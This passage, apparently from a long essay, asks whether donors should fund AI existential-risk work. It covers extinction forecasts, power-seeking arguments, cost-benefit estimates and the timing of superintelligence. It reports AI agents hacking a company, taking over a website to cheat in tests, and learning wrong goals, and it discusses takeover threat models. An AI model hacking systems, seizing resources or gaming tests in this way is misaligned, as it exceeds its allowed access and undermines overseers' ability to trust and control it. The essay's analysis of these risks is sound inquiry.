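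Part of the link is direct, since Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also a president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenics movement's racism and contempt for disabled people persist among those trying to build artificial general intelligence, and that talk of benefiting humanity helps companies escape responsibility for the harm their products do now. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres applies this argument to both sides of the dispute between AI enthusiasts and people who fear extinction, tracing them to common origins. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, announces plans for an "anti-TESCREAL institute" to advise newly elected progressives in the US Congress.

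The grouping helps explain why enthusiasts and pessimists share so many assumptions about how powerful AI will become. It is less useful for predicting what anyone will do, because it includes both people who want to stop the development of superintelligence and people who want to speed it up. Hendrycks shares the fear of extinction but attacks utilitarians for some of the same reasons Torres does.

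Descent from eugenics also does not show that an idea is false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation and regression, which medical researchers use every day. An idea should be judged by whether it keeps what was wrong with eugenics, which ranked people by their supposed quality and treated those at the bottom as obstacles to a better population. Successionists who think that more intelligent beings should replace less intelligent ones come very close to this, but longtermists who simply want to prevent extinction do not, because saving everyone requires no ranking.

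The total view falls somewhere between them. It gives no weight to intelligence as such, and it counts the suffering of a disabled person or a hen in full. But if digital minds could turn the same energy into far more happiness than humans can, a strict total utilitarian would have to give them the energy, even if humans died for lack of it.

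## The forecasts and the charge of speculative futurism

How bad extinction would be matters to a donor only if AI might really cause it. Many critics dismiss the forecasts as speculative futurism, their name for basing present decisions on unverified scenarios about distant or radical technology. Some object that the technology is imaginary, some that the probabilities are invented, and some that attention to the far future distracts from harm happening now. These complaints need separate answers, because someone could expect very powerful AI within two years and still think that nobody can honestly put a percentage on extinction.

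### How high a probability the calculation needs

A billion dollars' worth of bednets saves about 250,000 lives. If the same sum spent on AI safety prevents one in a hundred AI catastrophes, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, the two do equal good when

future lives × probability of catastrophe × 1/100 = 250,000

With 10^24 future lives, AI safety does more good if the probability of catastrophe is above one in 40 quadrillion. The threshold rises to one in four million with 10^14 lives, and to one in 2,000, or 0.05 per cent, with fifty billion lives, the figure for a world that stays very dangerous.

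In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan objected to arguments that rely on minute probabilities. Her example comes from Bostrom, who estimated that 10^52 people could live if humanity masters interstellar travel and uploads minds to computers. If that estimate has a 1 per cent chance of being right, and someone can lower the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, the expected gain is 10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives. That is 10^21 times as many as a billion lives, though Srinivasan says a hundred billion times, which is far too low on these figures. This reasoning leads a movement that began with malaria nets to recommend spending more money on computers.

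Srinivasan thinks the more uncertain the figures are, the less a calculation adds to our ordinary sense of what is worth doing. She also worries that people can get whatever answer they want from such a loose method, and people in Silicon Valley want to hear that their work has overwhelming humanitarian importance. Both criticisms are fair against anyone who relies on 10^52 lives. They are weaker against a donor who assumes fifty billion, because one in 2,000 is an ordinary sort of risk, and the donor has to ask whether the real probability is higher or lower.

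### Whether the technology is imaginary

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, makes the broadest case that superintelligence belongs to science fiction. Researchers have no precise definition of intelligence, so Grba thinks they cannot tell how close any system is to surpassing humans. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes how such a system might take over the world, but treats its existence as obviously plausible and does not explain how it would arise. The idea of superintelligence also assumes that thinking is a kind of computation, a view many neuroscientists reject. Grba also sees no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would think of domination on its own and adopt it as a goal.

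AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, has a more political objection. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), accuses longtermists of technological determinism. It quotes MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote that the effective cognitive labour of AI models was growing more than twentyfold a year, and that business could go on as usual only if these trends stopped. AlgorithmWatch argues that once people accept such a forecast, they stop asking whether anyone should build superintelligence and ask only how to align it.

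The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a more moderate position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but they distinguish inventing a method from turning it into products and getting institutions to adopt them. Adoption usually takes decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so on this view people will have time to keep control of AI.

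Recent evidence counts against the claim that the technology is imaginary. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

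Progress in AI has made several sceptical claims outdated. Grba considered it a fallacy to infer greater autonomy from greater problem-solving ability, but models now complete tasks that would take a person more than three working days. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) note that some critics dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect" without seriously considering that they might become the basis of autonomous agents, as they since have. By METR's measure, the trends that MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolated have continued. The lack of a definition of intelligence has not mattered much either, since METR can time a task without one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that an AI need only surpass enough human capabilities, not all of them, to become very dangerous (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance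 AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026).

Other sceptical claims have held up. METR's tasks mostly involve software and have checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about how soon hospitals or ministries will hand over important decisions, the subject of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. AlgorithmWatch is also right that nobody has to build superintelligence, and an accurate forecast of what companies will do without intervention does not justify letting them do it.

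### From capability to extinction

A system that can do three days of a programmer's work is not thereby a threat to humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the standard argument for the danger, which he takes from Carlsmith. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
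3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans.
5. This will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Recent progress makes it more likely that people can and will build such agents. Thorstad's target is the usual reason for expecting the agents to seek power, that power helps with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, and Thorstad finds three claims of increasing strength in it:

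- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument needs the strongest claim, but its defenders often argue only for the weakest. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To show that AI agents would take over, defenders must show both that power would be useful to the agents and that the agents would care so little about anything else that they would accept a catastrophe to get it.

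Defenders point to systems that learned the wrong goal. One team wanted a system to stack a red toy brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top once it released the brick. The system stood the red brick on its end instead. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue the keys themselves and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that a language model understands far more about what people want. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model far from the best available, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave the correct moral reasons.

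A model's answers to questions are weak evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task. According to CBS News, a model that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own, and Anthropic and Meta soon acknowledged hacks by their own systems. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) adds that a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German website that anyone could edit and used it to cheat in tests. An agent can evidently seize resources without a concept of domination, which answers Grba's objection. But these incidents support only the claim that agents sometimes pursue power, and cheating in a test is very far from disempowering humanity.

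Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents will seek power. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), works roughly by counting. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room where it can choose between two other outcomes. It values the three outcomes at 1, 2 and 3 in some order. In two of the six possible orders it values being switched off most, and in the other four it does better by staying on. If the room offered 99 outcomes instead of two, staying on would be better in 99 per cent of orders. In general, for most ways of assigning an agent's values to outcomes, it does better by keeping more options open, and it has no options once it is switched off.

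Thorstad objects that agents do not get their values by shuffling. A man could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If we shuffled the values he puts on these four acts, three-quarters of the results would favour a crime, but a decent man does not prefer helping merely by luck. Likewise, training is imperfect but does not pick an AI's values at random.

He also imagines giving the agent another option, Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that it can never leave. Turner's method of counting implies that most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there, so the danger would be easy to remove. If a clever agent might instead notice that life in Dreamland is much the same as being switched off, then we can infer little about what it will choose from the number of states available, and the original argument about shutdown fails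 too.

These objections succeed against the theorem as a forecast, but they do less damage to the case for grants, because a donor does not need to believe that a wide range of agents would probably try to take over. Even with only fifty billion lives at stake, the donor needs to believe only that the chance of some system causing a catastrophe is just over one in 2,000, and to accept Greaves and MacAskill's assumption about what the money achieves. The theorem's failure to show that a takeover is likely does not show that the chance of catastrophe is lower than that. Thorstad reasonably answers that the policy interest in this risk, and the money spent on it, require a correspondingly strong argument.

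In October 2026 METR examined the danger from existing models more directly, reviewing Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Sceptics can cite this review as evidence that current models are not about to kill everyone, but that evidence rests mainly on limited capabilities, which by METR's own figures are growing quickly.

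### Where the percentages come from

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites the most familiar estimate, from surveys of machine learning researchers. The median respondent saw a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median was again 5 per cent for AI causing extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, but 10 per cent for the same outcome happening because humans could not control AI. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause this outcome, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, and the gap may be partly chance, but it suggests that many answers were rough impressions.

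The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave participants months to exchange arguments. Some were specialists in particular risks and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. The discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent.

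The highest of these estimates came from inside an AI company. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed, put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years, and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* (2026).

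These warnings were about future models. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from present systems low and fears superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Coxon told CNN there is no risk of extinction right now because models are not intelligent enough to outsmart us. Their warnings are therefore compatible with METR's review.

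Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested that some of the messaging could be marketing, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. That fits poorly with what Hubinger said, because few investors want to hear that a company has no plan for controlling its main product. A better reason for caution is that people who think AI is harmless seldom take jobs making it safe, so a safety team's estimates will probably be higher than those of equally well-informed people elsewhere. Employees know more than outsiders about unreleased systems, but that knowledge is more useful for predicting what AI will be able to do than whether it will kill everyone.

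The estimates therefore range from 0.38 per cent by 2100 to more than 10 per cent within a decade. Whether this gap affects a donor's choice depends on how much grants reduce the risk, which none of these forecasts covers. Suppose again that fifty billion lives are at stake. If $1 billion prevents one AI catastrophe in a hundred, AI safety costs about $500 per expected life on the superforecasters' figure and $20 at 10 per cent, both less than the $4,000 for bednets. If $1 billion prevents only one in ten thousand, the cost is about $53,000 on the superforecasters' figure and $2,000 at 10 per cent, so the donor's choice depends on which forecast they believe.

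### Why nobody can check the estimates

We can check a weather forecaster who often predicts a 10 per cent chance of rain by seeing whether it rains on about a tenth of those days. We can't check forecasts of human extinction this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to check them. We would also learn very little from surviving. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10 per cent and another puts it at 0.4 per cent. If humanity survives the decade, the first person will have given that outcome a 90 per cent chance and the second 99.6 per cent, so the evidence favours the lower estimate by a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.

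We can test forecasters on nearer-term events. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters, who gave the lower estimate of extinction risk, were less accurate about the speed of progress, which is a reason to trust their risk estimate less. It is only a weak reason to trust the experts' 3 per cent more, since someone can be good at predicting AI's capabilities and bad at judging how dangerous they are.

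Grba argues that the arrival of superintelligence would be a unique event, so there are no precedents against which to calibrate a prediction. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, develops this argument by comparison with asteroids. People who start with different assumptions about asteroids will reach similar probabilities, because there is plenty of evidence of past impacts. For an unprecedented catastrophe, there is not enough data to choose between the competing models, so the resulting probability reflects the framework its author chose rather than the world.

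In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible bases for estimating the probability of extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from a well-tested theory. Extinction from AI has no past cases and no comparable theory, so forecasters have only their own judgement. Expressing that judgement as a percentage makes it look more scientific than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of these estimates, because citizens can reasonably reject the estimates.

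AlgorithmWatch similarly objects to treating polled experts' opinions as observed frequencies, and suspects that the method favours dangers with short causal chains. In one longer chain, human rights violations might weaken democracy, which might prevent countries from cooperating, which might leave humanity unable to deal with a later threat. AlgorithmWatch thinks that this path to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI, but that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. It concedes that establishing how common this bias is would take empirical research.

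In *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods (2021) question how the study of existential risk reasons. They argue that being rational there has come to mean quantifying, with methods like those insurers use. Grba, who draws on their book, would rather begin with existentialism, the philosophy of Sartre and others, which developed amid world wars and racism. It starts from what people live through instead of from probabilities. That might help a donor understand what a catastrophe would mean, but it would not help much in dividing a budget between malaria and AI.

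The critics are right that these percentages are not measurements, and anyone who gives one to a decimal place is claiming knowledge that nobody has. But a donor who ignores AI because the probability is unknown is acting as if it were very low, which is also a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about government also applies less strongly to philanthropy, because a grant for safety research does not restrict anyone's freedom. A donor can reasonably say that the chance is probably between a fraction of a per cent and a few tens of per cent, and then see which choices look good across that range. This is much easier to defend than multiplying one guess by 10^24 and treating the product as evidence.

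### Whether talk of extinction displaces present harm

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was causing harm today. Critics who call extinction a distraction may be making any of three independent claims: that the moral theory ranks present suffering too low, that the public stops caring about it, or that money goes elsewhere.

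The philosopher Alice Crary makes the charge against longtermism in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). Her main example is climate change. Ord and MacAskill rank it below AI because they think some people would survive it, even if billions died. Crary objects that this ranking makes the people already dying from climate change look relatively unimportant, and that racialised and Indigenous groups suffer most. Ord grants that environmental damage could lead to extinction indirectly, by making politics less stable. Crary asks why an indirect cause should be any less urgent, and suspects that longtermists prefer AI because it looks like a problem they can solve without changing society.

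In their first chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, Schuster and Woods make the related complaint that Bostrom's definition of existential risk puts even planetary-scale violence in a less serious category if humanity can recover.

Singer wants effective altruists to return to fighting poverty, on the grounds that educating people and freeing them from poverty is as likely as almost anything to improve the future. Crary rejects this too, because she does not think better priorities would be enough. Effective altruists try to assess well-being from a detached "point of view of the universe", and she thinks nobody can recognise injustice from there, because that takes knowledge of history and of how institutions keep people down. For the same reason, she holds that it makes no sense to ask in the abstract whether creating more happy people makes the world better. If she is right, the calculation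 is meaningless as well as uncertain.

Crary is right that, under strong longtermism, no present harm can compete with AI safety if $100 spent on it does as much good as saving a trillion lives. Her claim that the question about happy people is empty is less convincing, because ordinary Americans could answer it when Schubert and colleagues asked them, even though their answers were close to neutral. Her argument also does not apply to donors who want to prevent extinction for Frick's or Scheffler's reasons, since neither philosopher adds up well-being from a detached point of view.

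Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 to test whether news about existential risk from AI makes the public stop caring about present harms. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

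As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The next table shows how much the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
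| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

If extinction stories distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and that drop did not recur in the larger study a few weeks later. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the drop of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual significance threshold, and only the rise of 0.18 clearly passed it. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

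Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. Mudd (2026), in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, offers an explanation from the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that people can build things whose effects they cannot imagine. On this view, the end of humanity remains abstract even to people who can picture a destroyed city.

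The experiments have clear limits. Participants read a few headlines once and answered soon afterwards, which is very different from following the news for years. They also rated each risk on its own scale, so they could express more concern about one without expressing less about another. This matters because Coleman and colleagues found that extinction risk loses its high priority when people have to rank it against other issues.

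Funding involves trade-offs, as the ranking does, because a foundation can spend each dollar only once. AlgorithmWatch notes that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, and argues that this neglects nearer dangers, such as chatbots that manipulate people's emotions. In her statement for Open to Debate's *Debate about Effective Altruism* (2024), Crary adds that longtermists' funders are themselves rushing to build artificial general intelligence, and that some of the safety money therefore goes to protecting people from the funders' own products.

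As Bristow and colleagues report, some people in AI safety deny that there is an imbalance of resources. Funding for work on present harms continued after warnings about extinction became prominent in 2023. That August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, after a grant of $570,000 over five years in 2021. Funding since the warnings might have been larger, though, if nobody had been talking about extinction. Whether AI safety grants take money from other causes depends on what their donors would otherwise have done with it. For example, a grant takes money from the global poor if the donor would have bought bednets, but not if the donor would have given nothing.

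## The case that counts only people now alive

A donor can avoid the puzzles about people who may never exist by counting only the eight billion people alive today. Extinction would still be the worst disaster in history, because it would kill all of them. But on this view the loss is limited to those deaths, and the donor has to compare AI safety with other ways of preventing deaths.

### AI safety and bednets without future people

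Suppose that spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the chance that everyone dies by 0.001 percentage points (one in 100,000), the reduction that Greaves and MacAskill assume. With eight billion people alive, that saves 80,000 expected lives, at $12,500 each. If the same money lowers the chance by 0.01 points, it saves 800,000, at $1,250 each.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the cost of saving a life at between $3,500, for vitamin A supplements, and $5,500, for bednets. AI safety costs more than twice as much per life saved as bednets on the first assumption and less than a quarter as much on the second. The two cost the same per life if $1 billion lowers extinction risk by about 0.0023 percentage points.

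Both examples assume a reduction in risk that nobody has measured. GiveWell's figures contain guesswork too. GiveWell (2017) describes many of its estimates as "extremely rough", and in 2011 its staff found errors that had made a published estimate wrong by a factor of about 100. But they could find those errors because the estimate rested on data they could check. GiveWell starts from studies of how many deaths a programme prevents and records of what delivery costs, whereas no study could show that an assumed risk reduction of 0.001 points should have been 0.0001.

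Whether a reduction of 0.0023 percentage points is plausible depends on how likely the catastrophe is. If the chance is 10 per cent, $1 billion has to eliminate only 1/4,400 of the risk to match bednets. If the chance is 0.38 per cent, the median superforecaster's estimate for extinction by 2100, it has to eliminate about 1/170. A donor who already finds the danger alarming can therefore prefer AI safety without counting future generations.

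The comparison changes a little if we count years of life instead of lives. Bednets mostly save small children, whereas the average person alive has about 40 years left. The AI grant therefore costs about $310 per year of life on the first assumption and $31 on the second. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) sets a threshold of $100 per year of healthy life for its global health grants. The threshold had been about $50, but the foundation now expects to give away much more money, so it will have to fund less cost-effective programmes.

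The date of a catastrophe also matters to a donor who counts only people now alive. A catastrophe in 2035 would kill most of them decades early, while one in 2120 would kill almost none of them because nearly all will already have died. Forecasts for the whole century therefore overstate what is at stake for this donor, and forecasts for the next decade or two matter most.

### What a government would pay

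Governments of rich countries will pay far more than $5,500 to save one of their own citizens. Their economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive partly from what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms and from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a low estimate of about $7 million.

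In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this ordinary method to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. Their calculation for the United States has four steps.

1. **The risk.** They take Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade. An American's own chance of dying in such a disaster in the next decade is then about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
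2. **The cost.** They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes prototype vaccines, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research.
3. **The effect.** They expect the package to lower the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. In other words, if we imagine a thousand worlds that fit what we know about ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them.
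4. **The benefit.** That reduction saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost by more than half. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package would pass a cost-benefit test even if nobody else counted. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

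They chose cautious values for a life and for the discount rate, but their estimate of the package's effect is their own judgement, and the cautious version has little room for error. If the package prevented a catastrophe in one world in 2,000 instead of one in 1,000, its benefit would be $323 billion, which is less than its cost. The result is also mainly about pandemics, because pandemic defences account for about $300 billion of the cost, while AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion.

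We can apply the same test to AI safety alone. If $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, it saves 3,300 Americans in expectation, at about $300,000 each. Even if we halve the benefit to allow for discounting, the cost per life is less than a tenth of what the Department of Transportation would pay on its low estimate. On this assumption, AI safety is a worse buy than bednets but a far better buy than much of what the American government does to save lives.

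Unlike a government, which puts its own citizens first, a philanthropist can help anyone. Judged as philanthropy, Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package looks expensive. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves five million people worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each, and GiveWell's charities would save about fifteen times as many for the same money. A donor might do better by persuading the government to pay. If a $10 million campaign had a 1 per cent chance of getting the whole package funded, it would save 50,000 lives in expectation, at $200 each, though this leaves out what taxpayers would otherwise have done with the $400 billion.

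Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reaches a similar conclusion from the Covid-19 pandemic in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He points out that Americans in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to deal with a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3 per cent of them. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no value. Covid is an imperfect precedent because people could see infections fall when they stayed at home. Nobody can observe the risk from AI falling in that way, and the right budget depends heavily on whether the spending works.

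### Does longtermism "overshoot"?

If present people's interests already justify a large increase in spending, advocates may not need to appeal to future people. Shulman and Thornley go further and argue that governments cannot base their policy on such an appeal. The usual longtermist argument starts from the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. They think this argument "overshoots" because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk.

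A project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save a third of an American life in expectation. If the US government valued each life at $7 million and counted only its present citizens, it would pay up to about $2.3 million for the project. If it also counted 10^14 future lives, it would pay up to $700 billion.

Shulman and Thornley suggest that such a government might pay scientists large salaries not to work on technologies that add even slightly to the risk. It might also build underground colonies whose residents never leave and who train to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care, parks and the arts, which voters would not tolerate for long.

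*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a planner with an infinite time horizon who faces a risk of around 1 per cent. The planner would give up at least 10 per cent of all consumption, every year for ever, to be rid of it. That figure is for removing the risk completely, which no one is offering to do.

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The most effective ways to reduce existential risk already pass that test, and further measures achieve less once these are in place. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this decade that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10 per cent chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Suppose also that safer laboratories would halve the first chance and better detection would halve the second. Whichever measure is adopted first removes half a percentage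 point of risk, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point.

One exception is what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, such as refuges, which do little for people alive today. They propose counting what citizens would willingly pay for these goods on moral grounds. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists may try to persuade people to pay more, but Shulman and Thornley want them to commit not to lobby, even in private, for more than citizens are willing to pay.

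Ord disagreed with the charge of overshooting in a published reply. He pointed out that someone can believe people matter equally whenever they live without demanding vast sacrifices, just as they can believe people matter equally wherever they are born. A longtermist can accept limits on what morality may ask of a person, and stricter limits on what a government may force people to give up for others. Also, some reasons to prevent extinction, like Frick's and Scheffler's, do not involve adding up future lives. For example, someone might see humanity as a partnership between generations and not want their own generation to break it.

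Ord also denied that longtermists' actual proposals go too far. In *The Precipice* he suggested that the world spend at least a hundred times more on existential risks than it did, which would still be only around 0.1 per cent of its income, and perhaps 1 per cent in the longer term. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion, spread over the decade, is less than 0.2 per cent of American GDP a year, a share close to Ord's 0.1 per cent.

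They replied that they had meant only the best-known longtermist argument, which relies on an enormous future population. They accepted that other arguments do not overshoot, but said that a government cannot use these to work out how much a project must reduce the risk per billion dollars to deserve funding. Ord is right that a longtermist can consistently stop at 1 per cent, but the reason for stopping there is a judgement about fairness and politics. That judgement would be much the same if the future held a thousand times more people, so the size of the future population hardly affects the budget.

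### Why funders changed their language

Several funders now describe their work in terms that someone who cares only about living people could accept. When Alexander Berger became its co-chief executive, Open Philanthropy still called half of its grantmaking "longtermist" and judged those grants by something like how far they raised the probability of "a very long-lasting, positive future". It judges grants in its later Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio by how far they reduce the chance of an event "that endangers billions of people", according to its glossary. Its stated reason is that these dangers could kill many people soon. The foundation had already dropped the word "near-termist" for its health grants because the label wrongly suggested that these grants ignored future generations.

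Giving What We Can made a similar change, from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks". One of its researchers explained that donors with different values can support the same work. Some want to protect future generations, while others think catastrophes are likely enough in the next few decades that preventing them is the best way to help people alive today. The researcher denied that public relations was the motive and said the organisation would still recommend projects that make sense only to longtermists.

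Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme in October 2025, from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025), the programme's focus on risks had led some people to think, wrongly, that the foundation opposed AI or technology in general. The new name also leaves room for grants that help people benefit from AI. The foundation said that most of the money would still go to preventing catastrophes and that it would choose grants in the same way as before.

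Some effective altruists complain that the movement is drifting away from longtermism and that this affects what it funds. The researcher from Giving What We Can, speaking personally, shared the disappointment and agreed that the shift affects priorities. The complaint is weak if only the name changes, but stronger if grantmakers start judging grants by a different question. A refuge for a few thousand people might greatly raise the probability of a long future while doing almost nothing for billions of people in danger. A grantmaker who sincerely switched from asking how much a grant improves the odds of a long future to asking how much it helps those billions would stop funding the refuge.

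### Killing most people and killing everyone

The two views differ about more than the refuge. Parfit showed this by comparing a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone. The second war is only slightly worse than the first if only living people count, but far worse if future generations count too.

This can reverse a donor's priorities. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1 per cent. He puts existential risk from AI at 10 per cent. Suppose two projects cost the same, and the first cuts all the nuclear risks by a tenth while the second cuts the AI risk by a hundredth. If a nuclear war would kill five billion people and an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, the projects compare as follows.

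| | Nuclear project | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of the disaster | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| Expected deaths prevented | 25 million | 8 million |
| Fall in existential risk | 0.01 points | 0.1 points |

A donor who counts only living people should choose the nuclear project, and one who cares mainly about the long-term future should choose the AI project. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge this difference but expect it to have little effect on total existential risk, because the best AI work would already have been funded on cost-benefit grounds. They also note that a nuclear war could leave humanity more vulnerable to other disasters, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it appears in the table.

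### How soon to build superintelligence

The two cases differ most over how fast to develop AI, because superintelligent AI might also save people now alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Every day, 170,000 people die. If a superintelligent AI could cure ageing, some people now alive would die during any delay and lose the chance of a much longer life.

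Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it. With it, everyone who survives would have the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

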